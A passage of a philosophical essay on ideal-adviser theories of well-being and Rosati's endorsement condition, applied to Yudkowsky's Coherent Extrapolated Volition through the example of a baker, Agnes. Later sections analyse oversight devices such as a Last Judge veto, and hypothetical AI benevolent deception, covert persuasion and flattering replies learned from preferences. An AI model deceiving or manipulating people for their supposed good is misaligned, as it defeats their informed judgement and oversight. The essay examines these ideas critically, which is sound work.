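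The BEARS reviewer replies that Rosati has not shown the adviser to be impossible, only that attempts to imagine her lead to vexing problems. A defender could also require less information, such as everything the person herself is capable of knowing, and the reviewer thinks Rosati might accept such an account. The adviser would then no longer have to be a chameleon. But if a woman is incapable of sympathy, her adviser would be unable to appreciate a sympathetic life. If the adviser prefers an obtuse life, that may be only because she doesn't understand the alternative.

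### Living the lives in turn

An adviser who lived the lives one after another and chose at the end would get an inaccurate impression of every life but the first, at least wherever novelty matters. As Sobel objected in 1994, someone who had already been through many possible first kisses could not experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anyone would.

Experience can also change a person's standards. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, she will acquire higher literary standards, which the book won't meet, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. An adviser who lived both lives, starting with the writing life, would take the higher standards with her into the other. If she lived the writing life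 second, she would still have those standards when she came to choose.

Suppose, then, that the adviser forgets each life before she starts the next, so that in each one she can experience a first kiss as her first. To compare the lives, she must still remember them all at the end, and she will look back on them with a particular temperament. If she is timid by then, she can remember that she loved danger without feeling again what was so good about it. Remembering a thousand lives all at once might also leave her unable to judge anything.

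She could instead give each life a mark out of ten before forgetting it, and compare the marks afterwards. But Cheragh might give the same novel nine by her present standards and four by her later ones, and she couldn't tell from the marks which standards to use. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether we can compare such valuations between a person's different selves.

A defender can fairly point out that people do compare lives they have lived. A woman who has spent ten years in a village and ten in a city may have a settled and well-founded preference between them, although her memory is imperfect and the village has changed her. This shows that experience can inform a choice. A full-information theorist needs more, because on his view her good consists in what she would want once she had been fully informed. If that depends on which life she lived first or on what she was allowed to remember,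 he has to say which way of informing her counts or accept that her good is to that extent indeterminate.

### An adviser who would rather be dead

An adviser used to knowing everything and reasoning perfectly might find the actual person's life dreadful, much as a concert violinist might dread living without her hands. The adviser might even want her actual self to die rather than live like that. A full-information theorist would then have to say that death was best for the actual person, even though her life was going well by any ordinary standard.

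Defenders can reply that the adviser's own life is not among the options, and that she can still rank the lives open to the actual woman, however poor they look by comparison. But that ranking does not settle whether even the best of them is preferable to death, and a theory of well-being ought to settle that too. Railton's device of having the adviser expect to take the woman's place makes this problem worse, because the adviser must then anticipate losing nearly everything she knows, as a scholar might anticipate dementia.

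A better reply is that full information includes how the life feels to the woman herself, who doesn't miss what she never had. An adviser who remembered this would see that her own dread was of the decline, and would not count it against the life. That seems right, but full information and faultless reasoning don't guarantee that the adviser's wishes will change to match. The theorist can stipulate that wishes arising from this dread don't count. But if his reason is that they are a poor guide to how good the life is, he already has a view about how good it is that doesn't come from the adviser.

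### Why she should listen

Even a perfectly coherent adviser might have no authority over the person she advises. In an example from the BEARS review, a woman freely points out her friends' faults and failures. To grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, her adviser must empathise with them. The woman lacks empathy, so an empathetic adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself wants her to. Murphy compares this objection to one made against John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would agree to in an imagined contract. Critics questioned whether imaginary agreements could bind real people.

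The objection is especially awkward for desire theorists. Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces desire theories to the intuition that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to her own ends, so a theory with an alien adviser conflicts with the intuition behind it. Rosati later wrote that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any desire theory of welfare.

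Sobel thinks critics exaggerate the alienation. A person need not feel alienated from a good merely because she didn't know she would like it. If she would love butter pecan ice cream if she tried it, then it suits her, even if she doesn't want any now. Parents appeal to this when they tell a child, "try it, you might like it." People also ask locals which restaurants are good, and a person would be very strange if she refused to ask because the desires she would form on hearing the answer seemed threateningly alien.

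These examples are convincing because the person's tastes stay the same and only her knowledge improves. Visitors ask locals they expect to be like them in the relevant ways. The tactless woman, however, would have to defer to someone who came to care about different things than she does in the course of becoming informed.

Beaulieu (1997) defends full-information accounts against another of Rosati's objections. Rosati argues that these accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be, since people may have ideals that conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of her motivational system. Pettigrew's example of Giang fits this reply well. Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. An adviser who took account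 of this wish could recommend more evenings with his witty friend Gail, and Giang could see why. The tactless woman may have no such ideal. If she has never wished to be more sympathetic, and does not wish it when calm and clear-headed, Beaulieu's reply gives her no reason to listen to her adviser.

### Why correct anyone's wishes?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, challenges subjectivists to explain why they want an adviser at all. As Sobel reports the argument, someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check her watch's batteries, because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, the watch would always be right, and that reason would disappear. Subjectivists think that attitudes make things good, so why should they prefer corrected attitudes to the ones people already have? The natural answer, that corrected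 attitudes are more accurate, assumes that there are facts about the person's good for them to be accurate about.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports James Griffin's claim that desires are subordinate to what is good, and that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. Someone who believes this has an excellent reason to want desires to be informed, but on this view desires should follow what is good and do not make it good. Sobel includes Griffin among the philosophers who have developed or endorsed full-information accounts, so Enoch's suspicion about what makes those accounts appealing has some basis.

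Another answer Enoch considers is that informed desires give more believable verdicts than uninformed ones. He grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks a theory needs a further rationale, because in principle we could construct a great many theories that gave the right verdicts. David Lewis suggested that people already idealise in practice, since they try to imagine a thing more fully when they are unsure whether it would be good for them. Enoch replies that they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, in independent facts about value that clearer imagination would help them detect. He concedes that his argument leaves room for subjectivists who propose to revise the ordinary understanding of value. Sobel observes that many prominent subjectivists offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

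Sobel's own answer is that the adviser needs to get right what the options are like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first. They can also run it double-blind, so that no one steers it towards a favoured result. These precautions all help her know how each flavour tastes, and none requires the testers to assume that she has a favourite independently of what she prefers.

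Sobel adds that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, not for its object as it really is. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage as she imagines it, and would lose the desire if she knew what it would be like. A subjectivist who says that people benefit from getting what they want can therefore give special authority to informed desires, because they are more truly desires for their objects. Sobel also doubts that anyone chose full information to rig the results, since critics regularly complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want.

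This answers Enoch's challenge where information corrects a mistaken picture of an option. It does not justify every condition that theorists have built into idealisation. A person can have an accurate idea of a marriage without knowing the population of Peru, and Sobel notes that Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination. Nor does the rationale explain why the adviser should be calm or have coherent desires. In Dorsey's view, both critics and defenders have overlooked the very different roles that idealisation can play in a subjectivist theory. Sobel's rationale also requires the adviser to have a perfect forecast of each option, which he came to doubt in 1994 because of the example of first kisses. He admits that an idealisation loses this support to the extent that it cannot provide such a forecast.

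Subjectivists might do better to start from a person's actual desires. Murphy defends a theory on which a person's good is the fulfilment of those desires, with no requirement that she be fully informed. The usual counterexamples are less damaging than they look if we focus on what people want for its own sake. Bernard Williams described a man who wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, when it is petrol. Presumably he wanted a gin all along, and knowing the facts would only help him get one. Loeb's examples of the poison and the plan to become a lifeguard seem open to the same treatment. Sobel discusses a similar proposal by Donald Hubin, who says that when someone is disappointed to get what she thought she wanted, this is a sign that she never had an intrinsic desire for it. The proposal might fit our judgements about cases as well as full-information accounts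 do. Enoch responds that Hubin must then explain why intrinsic desires count and others don't.

That demand is easier to meet, because people want most means only for what they lead to. Appealing to simpler desires also avoids the problems of the chameleon and the thousand lives. It helps less when a person's intrinsic desires are in doubt. Aneri is not mistaken about how to get self-direction, but she is unsure how much it should matter to her compared with conformity. Her present desires favour conservation only because she has not yet joined the police.

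### When idealisations disagree

Anyone who appeals to a person's idealised attitudes has to choose an idealising procedure. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable relative to a person depends on the attitudes she would have after such a procedure. He considers everything a person might value, not only her own good, but the difficulties he finds also affect full-information accounts of well-being.

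These problems would not affect a robot whose makers had given it a single aim, such as making paperclips. We could increase its knowledge, keep the aim fixed, and check that the improved robot still pursued it. Human beliefs, values and habits of thought are too entangled for us to do the same with a person. The procedure is supposed to determine what a person's values are, so we cannot first identify them and then require the procedure to preserve them.

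Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Should his idealised self have read it? He may regard the book as brainwashing, but after reading it he would regard it as a revelation. Full information seems to include the novel, but an altruist could reasonably doubt that reading it would show him what he values. The order of reading may also matter, since two versions of him who read every book could end up with different values because one read this novel early.

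Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that we can justify without consulting the person, since someone who has it has no facts left to learn. But if the facts don't determine what to want for its own sake, knowing more of them won't resolve a conflict between two basic desires. The theorist has to add something, perhaps empathy or a rule for balancing principles against intuitions. Carlsmith asks why the adviser should judge when calm rather than when impassioned. If there is no independent truth to get right, any answer seems to bring in one of the theorist's own values.

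Using the person's actual attitudes to choose the procedure for reflection would make the choice hers. But she may be as divided about procedures as about everything else, and telling her to resolve this by the best procedure is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote using the best one. It is also unclear why her attitudes towards procedures should overrule her other attitudes. Someone who trusts a method of reflection may learn that it would destroy a value she cherishes, and conclude that she was wrong to trust it. She could not have been wrong if her trust at the time determined which method was right.

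Consulting a person's idealised attitudes is circular until someone says how to idealise them. It doesn't help to require that the person approve of the procedure afterwards, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith allows that the procedures might agree in the end, and that even partial agreement could be useful. For example, very few plausible versions of a person would want to spend her life eating as many bricks as possible, so she can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. But he does not think she can count on agreement about everything, and he concludes that a person must to some extent create her values by choosing which of her possible selves to trust.

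### How much the endorsement condition can settle

Rosati's endorsement condition also consults a person's attitudes towards procedures, but only as they would be when she is thinking as well as she ordinarily can. This partly meets Carlsmith's worry that she could never be wrong about a procedure, since she can be wrong about one she approves of only when drunk. It also suggests how a subjectivist could answer Enoch. He can justify correcting a person's wishes on the grounds that, when clear-headed, she cares about what she would want if they were corrected. He need not claim that the corrected wishes track independent facts. He still has to explain why this attitude should outrank her others, though he can point out, as Rosati does, that people already rely on their clear-headed judgement.

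Under this condition, the converted self's wishes cannot make anything good for the altruist if, when calm, he cares nothing for what he would want after reading the egoist novel. The same is true of the tactless woman and her empathetic adviser. Whether the condition excludes stranger advisers depends on how we read it. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, and who admits that he cannot explain its appeal. The ordinary Carlsmith is tempted to defer to whatever he would want if he really understood, but when he hears about the machines, he feels drawn to a world of happy puppies instead. The galactic adviser passes if the condition requires only a general inclination to defer, but probably fails if Carlsmith must also welcome the particular verdict.

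However, several procedures can satisfy the endorsement condition and still disagree. Suppose that Aneri, when calm and clear-headed, cares about what she would want after five years in the police and what she would want after five years in conservation, because in each case she would know the work. Each career would shape her values to suit it, and after either one she would want her actual self to choose that career. Both procedures satisfy the condition, so two-tier internalism allows that either career could be good for her, but it doesn't tell her which would be better.

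A theorist could count only what both versions of Aneri would want, but they disagree about the choice she has to make. Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves, and he discusses how to set the weights in the second half of his book. Aneri might have a clear-headed preference about the weights too, and Rosati's approach would then let her use it. But she might just as easily have none, and then it would be natural to say that neither career is better for her and that she may choose whichever she likes. If she joins the police and is glad of it five years later, that won't show that she chose correctly, since she would have been just as glad to have gone into conservation.

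## How coherent extrapolated volition compares with the condition

A theorist can say that neither career is better for Aneri and stop there, but someone who builds a very powerful AI has to give it an aim. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the AI should correct people's wishes and then act on them. He wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody knew how to build such an AI, and he set that question aside.

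Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred thinks it is in box A and asks for that one. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if he were different in certain ways. Here the only difference is that he would know which box holds the diamond.

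The full proposal changes much more. The AI would model each person's mind and predict what she would want if she knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person she wishes she were, and had grown up farther together with other people. It would then act where people's predicted wishes agreed. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson later called the part that concerns one person "personal CEV", and this is the part we can compare with Rosati's condition.

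Yudkowsky intended the AI to leave people in charge of their own lives. He thought they would probably want only a small set of general background rules and some emergency help. The AI would use the extrapolation as a starting point, to find out what program people would want to run, and might then replace itself with that program. He expected to revise the proposal and said he might scrap it within a year.

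### Spread, muddle and distance

Nobody can observe a person's volition directly, so the AI would need to track how uncertain its predictions of it were. Yudkowsky suggests three measures, which he calls ad hoc.

- Spread is unpredictability. If the best available forecast is a 30 per cent chance that a man will want a banana tomorrow, his volition about the banana is spread out.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A man's volition is muddled if he wouldn't want the banana once he had it but would complain indignantly if he didn't get it.
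- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps were that led to it. At short distance she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At medium distance she would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, instead of guessing. Distance calls for a different kind of caution, under which our remote future selves should find it easier to stop things than to start them. If there is an 80 per cent chance that those selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a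 good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Of the three measures, distance is the closest to Rosati's endorsement condition, which requires a person to care, under ordinary optimal conditions, about what she would want under idealised ones. If a person would readily agree with a wish once it was explained to her, she will usually welcome learning that she would have it under idealised conditions. But distance mainly measures how hard the wish would be to explain, and she could fully understand the explanation without caring about the wish.

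### Agnes and her later selves

Agnes runs a bakery that her mother left to her and her sister Clare. Clare sold her half to Agnes and moved away, and they have barely spoken since. A supermarket chain has offered Agnes a good price for the building, but she wants to refuse and carry on as before. Suppose the AI extrapolates her wishes for her own life. After each change in the extrapolation, we can ask the actual Agnes Rosati's question, when she is calm and rested and has read her post. The question is whether she cares what the changed Agnes would want for her.

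The first step is to imagine that Agnes knows more. The actual Agnes doesn't know that a new road will take most of her passing trade, or that the pain in her hands is early arthritis. If she knew, she would want to sell the building and bake only for the Saturday market. The actual Agnes cares about this in much the same way as Fred would care about the diamond. She would say beforehand that she cared, and she would still care after hearing the answer, though it would sadden her. The endorsement condition therefore holds on both the general reading, which concerns her trust in whatever she would want, and the particular reading, which concerns her attitude to the specific result.

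Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on an explanatory website Yudkowsky contributed to, is more demanding because its idealized people know everything the AI knows. If this includes what each of Agnes's possible lives would be like from the inside, the difficulties about ideal advisers return. Agnes doesn't know about these difficulties and is content for now to defer to a better-informed version of herself.

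Next she thinks faster. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and who after another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. With an extra week, Agnes might realise that she could let the shop front and keep the ovens, and be grateful for the idea. But Yudkowsky also uses "faster" to include thinking with more neurons and computing power. Suppose an Agnes with a vastly larger brain concludes, by reasoning that the actual Agnes cannot follow, that she should give up baking altogether. Agnes often relies on reasoning she can't follow, such as her accountant's calculations about her pension, because she knows what the accountant is trying to achieve for her. She can't be sure what the larger-brained Agnes is trying to achieve for her, so she is doubtful, though she would like to hear more.

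The third change makes her more the person she wished she were. Yudkowsky's example is again Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and he hopes to grow into a celestial being who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, and counts this as a medium-distance extrapolation.

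Agnes has wished for years that she could stop resenting Clare. If she did, she would want Clare back in the business. The actual Agnes finds that prospect unpleasant, but she is glad to learn that she would want it, because she has long suspected that the resentment distorts her judgement. CEV looks most attractive here, because the change is deeper than learning about a road and produces a wish she doesn't now have, yet it satisfies the endorsement condition on both readings.

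The less resentful Agnes, however, also wants to change. She thinks she bore the grudge because she minded too much about the bakery, and she would like to be less attached to places and possessions. After that change, she begins to find attachments to particular people confining too, and wishes to be free of them. Eventually there is an Agnes who would want her actual self to sell up, leave the town, and live among strangers with equal goodwill towards everyone. Somebody explains all this to the actual Agnes, who understands every step but doesn't care what the detached Agnes would want for her. She had hoped to stop resenting Clare so that she could have a sister again, and the detached Agnes has lost interest in having one.

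The endorsement condition fails here on the particular reading. It also fails on the general reading if Agnes has thought about where such changes can lead and no longer trusts whatever results from them. She hasn't overlooked a fact or lost her temper. With enough education she would probably change her mind, so Yudkowsky might put the detached Agnes at medium distance. But that education would consist largely of turning her into the person whose authority is in question.

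The remaining change is that people would have "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky includes it because people make their decisions among other people, and he doesn't want the AI to predict what someone would become if she decided everything alone in a padded cell. He also hopes that company would make people kinder. If Agnes considers this change by itself, she cares what she would think after a year of talking things over with Clare and a few old friends. She is much less interested in what she would think after fifty years among strangers, since anyone may come to share her neighbours' wishes just by living next to them. Growing up with others also gives her no new reason to defer to the detached Agnes.

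So no single step in CEV is bound to fail the condition. Agnes can accept each step when it is small. The wish to be a better person takes her furthest from what she cares about, because the AI can apply it again to its own results. A theory that stopped at the less resentful Agnes would meet the condition. The stopping point would differ for other people, and a few might not have one.

Yudkowsky accepts a similar limit on what friends may do for one another. He thinks a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He does not apply this limit to the AI, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for those people's own good, whereas a well-made AI might have neither fault. He adds that a genie that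 explains why Fred's wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway does not help Fred.

These are good reasons for treating the AI differently if we are worried only about the helper, but they don't answer Agnes. She never suspected that the AI was wrong about what the detached Agnes would want, so making its predictions more reliable gives her no reason to care about them.

Agnes might still take a warning from someone whose advice she would ignore. If the detached Agnes foresaw that the supermarket's offer would end in a ruinous lawsuit, the actual Agnes would want to know. Yudkowsky's rule about cheesecake fits this attitude. But in a passage he added to the essay, he reclassified the rules about influence as features of a world people might later choose to live in. The starting procedure might still include them, but only if they didn't make it harder to move to a better one. The revised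 proposal therefore does not guarantee that distant selves will have less power to recommend than to forbid.

### "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated"

One clause of Yudkowsky's definition, that people's wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", seems designed to address Agnes's complaint. He explains that a person's volition should take into account only the desires and aspects of her personality that she would want included. The AI would determine whether Fred wants a particular desire included before working out what his volition favours.

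The clause's effect depends on who "we" are. If "we" are actual people, Agnes can insist on keeping her attachment to her sister, and the extrapolation will not produce the detached Agnes. The clause then works much like Rosati's second tier, with two differences. First, it deals with desires and traits one at a time, so Agnes could approve each one and still not care about the wishes they produced together. Second, it doesn't specify what state she must be in when she decides. On the day of a quarrel with Clare, she might want her resentment included and her affection left out. Rosati would consult her when she was calm, and a defender of CEV could adopt the same requirement.

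If "we" are the extrapolated people, then the people who approve the procedure are the ones it produced. The detached Agnes is very pleased with the changes that made her what she is, but so is anyone a cult has successfully indoctrinated. Yudkowsky recognizes the problem. He jokes that one could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. He thinks Fred would object, and he doesn't base this on how he imagines the leaves would wave, so the objection that counts is the actual Fred's.

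His answer to a reader's question suggests a view between the two readings. He denies that we can ask what definition of wisdom a person would choose if she were wiser, since we would already need the definition to answer. But we can ask what definition she would choose if she knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting, wiser self to choose again, and so on until the answers stop changing. He says the extrapolation has to start "from the foothills of your current self". On this view, each version of Agnes is approved by the one before it rather than certifying herself.

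This improves on self-approval, but it does not guarantee that the endorsement condition is met. Call the actual Agnes A₀ and her successive later selves A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ. Suppose that A₀ cares about what A₁ would want, A₁ cares about what A₂ would want, and so on up to Aₙ. It doesn't follow that A₀ cares about what Aₙ would want, which is what Rosati's question is about. Similarly, a woman may trust her doctor, and her doctor may trust his stockbroker, without her caring what the stockbroker thinks.

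A defender could reply that if Agnes trusts A₁, she should also trust A₁'s judgement about whom to trust next. Perhaps she would at first, and her general trust would then extend all the way to Aₙ. But she trusted A₁ to want good things for her. If she discovers that A₁'s choice of adviser leads to the detached Agnes, that is evidence that A₁ was less trustworthy on this subject than she had supposed.

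The definition's final clause, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", makes the difficulty worse, because it allows the AI to rewrite or replace the procedure. After that, the only safeguards are those the extrapolated people chose. Yudkowsky admits that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard, but he doesn't mind so long as people end up somewhere nice to live. This may be a sensible attitude for an engineer, but he thereby concedes that being best by its own standard cannot show that a procedure was the right one.

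Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the actual person a firmer role. It presents a theory of what is right, not a plan for an AI, and identifies what is right with the result of extrapolating the mind a person has now. If she took a pill that made her want to kill people, her wants would change, but killing would not become right. The theory also excludes influences that change people's minds without being valid arguments, such as a pattern of rotating pixels that in effect hacks the brain, and it decides which influences to exclude by conditions that "we would endorse". For Agnes as she is now, a long series of changes to her own wishes is rather like a very slow pill. If her present mind determines what counts, there must be some way for it to rule out such changes, and her clear-headed endorsement is the obvious candidate.

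None of this helps with newborn babies, who have no wishes about how anyone should extrapolate them. Yudkowsky worries that a baby's volition, extrapolated without help from adults, might not include becoming a human being. He says the baby's genes and parents aim at that, but nothing in a six-month-old's mind does. He has the same worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, and it is one of his reasons for starting with humanity's wishes taken together. Lin's newborns pose a similar problem for Rosati. She can reply that her condition applies only to persons, but the designer of an AI that will affect everybody can't leave out babies.

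### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky also considers letting someone look at the result before the AI acts on it. This Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would inspect the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. Yudkowsky is undecided whether a Last Judge is necessary, though he thinks a finished theory of safe AI might require one, and he insists that he would not trust the procedure blindly.

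He hesitates because he thinks the past should not have a veto over the future. He supposes that an American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been glad that slavery was gone, but that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thinks something about a good future is bound to horrify us too. So he allows the programmers to refuse an outcome but not to adjust it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If they refuse, he would let them try at most about three versions of the procedure. Choosing among three results gives them roughly 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future, and he thinks that people who need many more attempts are either incompetent or retrying until they get the answer they like.

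Arbital describes the same trade-off with ancient Greeks who have built such an AI. If they look at the result, they may be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and override it. If they refuse on principle to look, an undetected fault may turn their world into paperclips. Arbital again suggests, as a compromise, a single human judge who can send out only a yes or a no, perhaps from a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

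Agnes can trust CEV without knowing what the AI will do, because CEV takes account of information she lacks and leaves out the resentment she regrets. This trust is the general attitude in one reading of the endorsement condition. The other reading concerns a particular attitude, which requires someone to look at what the extrapolated people want and respond to it. The Last Judge is the only actual person the proposal gives that job.

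But Agnes is not the judge, and could be repelled by a future that a broad-minded stranger would let through. Yudkowsky wants the judge to be broad-minded so that ordinary repugnance will not stop the AI. The judge also gives one verdict on the whole outcome and decides only whether it is tolerable, so approval doesn't show that anybody welcomes the result. The judge can prevent some disasters that would leave everyone alienated, which is well worth doing, but this doesn't secure each person's own endorsement.

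The Arbital restatement includes another check, based on the wishes of the people who contributed to the project. The AI would extrapolate these wishes separately and use them to accept or reject the outcome for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated wishes would then decide on the new outcome, and a second rejection would end the attempt. This protects the contributors against a cruel majority. It does nothing for endorsement, because the voters are themselves extrapolated, and we need an actual person to tell us if extrapolated people have drifted too far from actual ones.

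Yudkowsky does not want the AI to report its conclusions to the public either. He thinks that if it argued with people, or even showed its reasoning, they would start asking it for answers instead of working out their own philosophies. He says they need a CEV "that will shut up and help". His concern is understandable, but if the AI stayed silent, Agnes could not find out what she would want, and so could not decide that she doesn't care about it.

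### A condition and a procedure

Agnes's case doesn't show that CEV is false, because CEV is a procedure for choosing what a powerful AI should aim at, and a procedure can't be true or false. Two-tier internalism, by contrast, states a necessary condition for something to be good for a person. People's wishes about what the AI should aim at include wishes about justice, other people and distant generations, as well as about themselves. A procedure can be the best one available even if it sometimes gives people things that are not good for them.

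Yudkowsky writes that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions if it disagreed with him, so he claims no authority that Rosati's condition could overturn. But he also says that the purpose is to help people. Whether the AI has helped Agnes depends partly on what is good for her, and if Rosati is right, the wishes of the detached Agnes cannot make anything good for her. Under that condition, CEV's defenders may still say that it is fair, or safer than the alternatives, but not that an outcome is good for Agnes merely because she would want it after enough extrapolation.

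The Arbital theory also rejects what it calls internalism, the idea that a valid moral argument must be able to move anyone who reasons without mistakes. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could follow every argument against killing people and remain unmoved. This doesn't conflict with Rosati, who claims only that Agnes's good must be something Agnes could care about, not that it must move such a machine.

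Muehlhauser and Williamson relied on a difference of this kind in 2013, when they considered whether Sobel's objections to ideal advisers also apply to personal CEV. Ideal-adviser theorists say what a person's good consists in, so their account has to give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV, as Muehlhauser and Williamson understand it, is a way for an AI to find out what a person values with reasonable but not necessarily perfect accuracy. An objection that would refute an ideal-adviser theory may therefore be only a minor problem for personal CEV.

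Muehlhauser and Williamson consider a version of personal CEV modelled on a proposal of Nick Bostrom's. The AI simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths. Some of them form a parliament, where they vote on the available choices and trade support with one another. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this deals with three of Sobel's four objections. The parliament can combine the views of a person's later selves when they disagree. Each member lives only one life, so none needs the amnesia between lives that might leave an adviser unable to judge those lives fairly or drive her insane.

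They don't think it clearly answers the fourth objection, that an adviser used to perfection might think the ordinary person better off dead. They also mention other problems. No member has lived all the lives being compared, so members may misjudge some of them. If most of the paths would drive the person mad, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad. And simulations accurate enough to be useful might be people to whom we would have obligations.

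The reply that a procedure need only approximate its target well is convincing when the target is definite. An inexact weather forecast can be useful because there will be actual weather for it to approximate. Yudkowsky says the AI would estimate what would happen if someone really inserted new knowledge into your mind, had you think for a year, and watched you grow for fifty years. That target is definite enough for Agnes and the new road. But where the result depends on which fifty years she lived through, a better approximation will only describe more precisely how the results vary. The parliament does produce a single answer in such cases, but the answer depends on its members and the rules for trading between them. A defender can say that this is tolerable in a procedure, and can add Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should not act when the results vary too much.

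Accuracy also has no bearing on endorsement. None of Sobel's four objections is that Agnes might hear a perfectly accurate report of what she would want and remain indifferent, so answering them does not answer Rosati's question. Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about what they value if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. This is sincere testimony that two people have the general attitude, but they gave it before hearing the votes.

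### Restatement and recent criticism

Arbital's restatement changes the list of improvements for an individual to more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and greater self-knowledge with some increase in self-control. The last of these mostly replaces "more the people we wished we were." This is a little safer for Agnes, since knowing that resentment drives her is less drastic than becoming whoever her improved self would like to be. However, the page concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others, and the detached Agnes would answer it differently from the actual Agnes.

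The restatement is also much more cautious about when to use CEV. It recommends first building a more limited AI that carries out particular tasks, and treats CEV as something a project's members might agree on for their second AI. Even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" may be too complicated to specify in advance, so the AI might first have to learn what people mean by their instructions.

Several recent papers reject CEV or keep only part of it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that the idea of a hidden goal for humanity is unhelpful, and that people instead have the "thick and particularistic morality" of their own cultures. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) likewise objects that defenders of CEV assume there is something "true and deep" for us to discover, and that they give it precedence even if they regard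 it as a limit no one can reach.

The charge of believing in a hidden truth is not quite fair to Yudkowsky, who thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand moral theory to find and said that people would have to reach the answer by making decisions. The complaint about precedence is stronger, because the extrapolated wish needs some justification for prevailing over the present one. If there is no independent truth for the extrapolated wish to track, the actual person's endorsement is one of the few explanations left. Agnes can endorse the wish about Clare. Her reasons concern one sister and one shop, so an appeal to endorsement need not assume that everyone has the same underlying values.

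*Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV as a forerunner of its own programme of building AI systems that support human flourishing. Unlike CEV, the programme pursues immediate, practical goals and doesn't assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. That assumption matters less for one person than it may seem. Yudkowsky allows that a volition may be too spread out or muddled to act on, and the detached Agnes is perfectly coherent, but Agnes rejects this version of herself because of what it wants.

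*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", meaning that only what people would want determines whether the AI has acted correctly. If an AI concluded that idealised people would approve of some benevolent deception, it would deceive actual people. The paper instead proposes holding AI systems to a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, whatever anyone's extrapolated wishes. It argues that people need these for almost any goal.

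Benevolent deception is especially awkward for the endorsement condition. Suppose a kinder and better-informed Agnes would want her actual self never to learn that Clare had spoken of her with contempt. The actual Agnes might well care, in general, about what such a person would want for her. Yet we can't ask her whether she would welcome this particular wish without revealing what it was meant to hide. A rule of honesty would prevent the AI from lying to her about Clare, but it would still allow the AI to persuade the mill to stop selling her flour, because the detached Agnes would want her to leave, and to tell her exactly why.

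## What value learning systems learn, and whether people would endorse it

Nobody knows how to extrapolate Agnes's volition, so a designer who wants to serve her has to start from what he can observe. Current AI systems learn how to treat people partly from the choices those people make between possible replies. The standard model of these choices is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Learning a score from comparisons

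Suppose Agnes, the baker who has fallen out with her sister Clare, complains about Clare to an AI system. It offers her two replies and asks which she prefers. Reply *a* assures her that she is completely in the right. Reply *b* is sympathetic but asks how the quarrel might look to Clare. On many such occasions, Agnes chooses *a* three times out of four.

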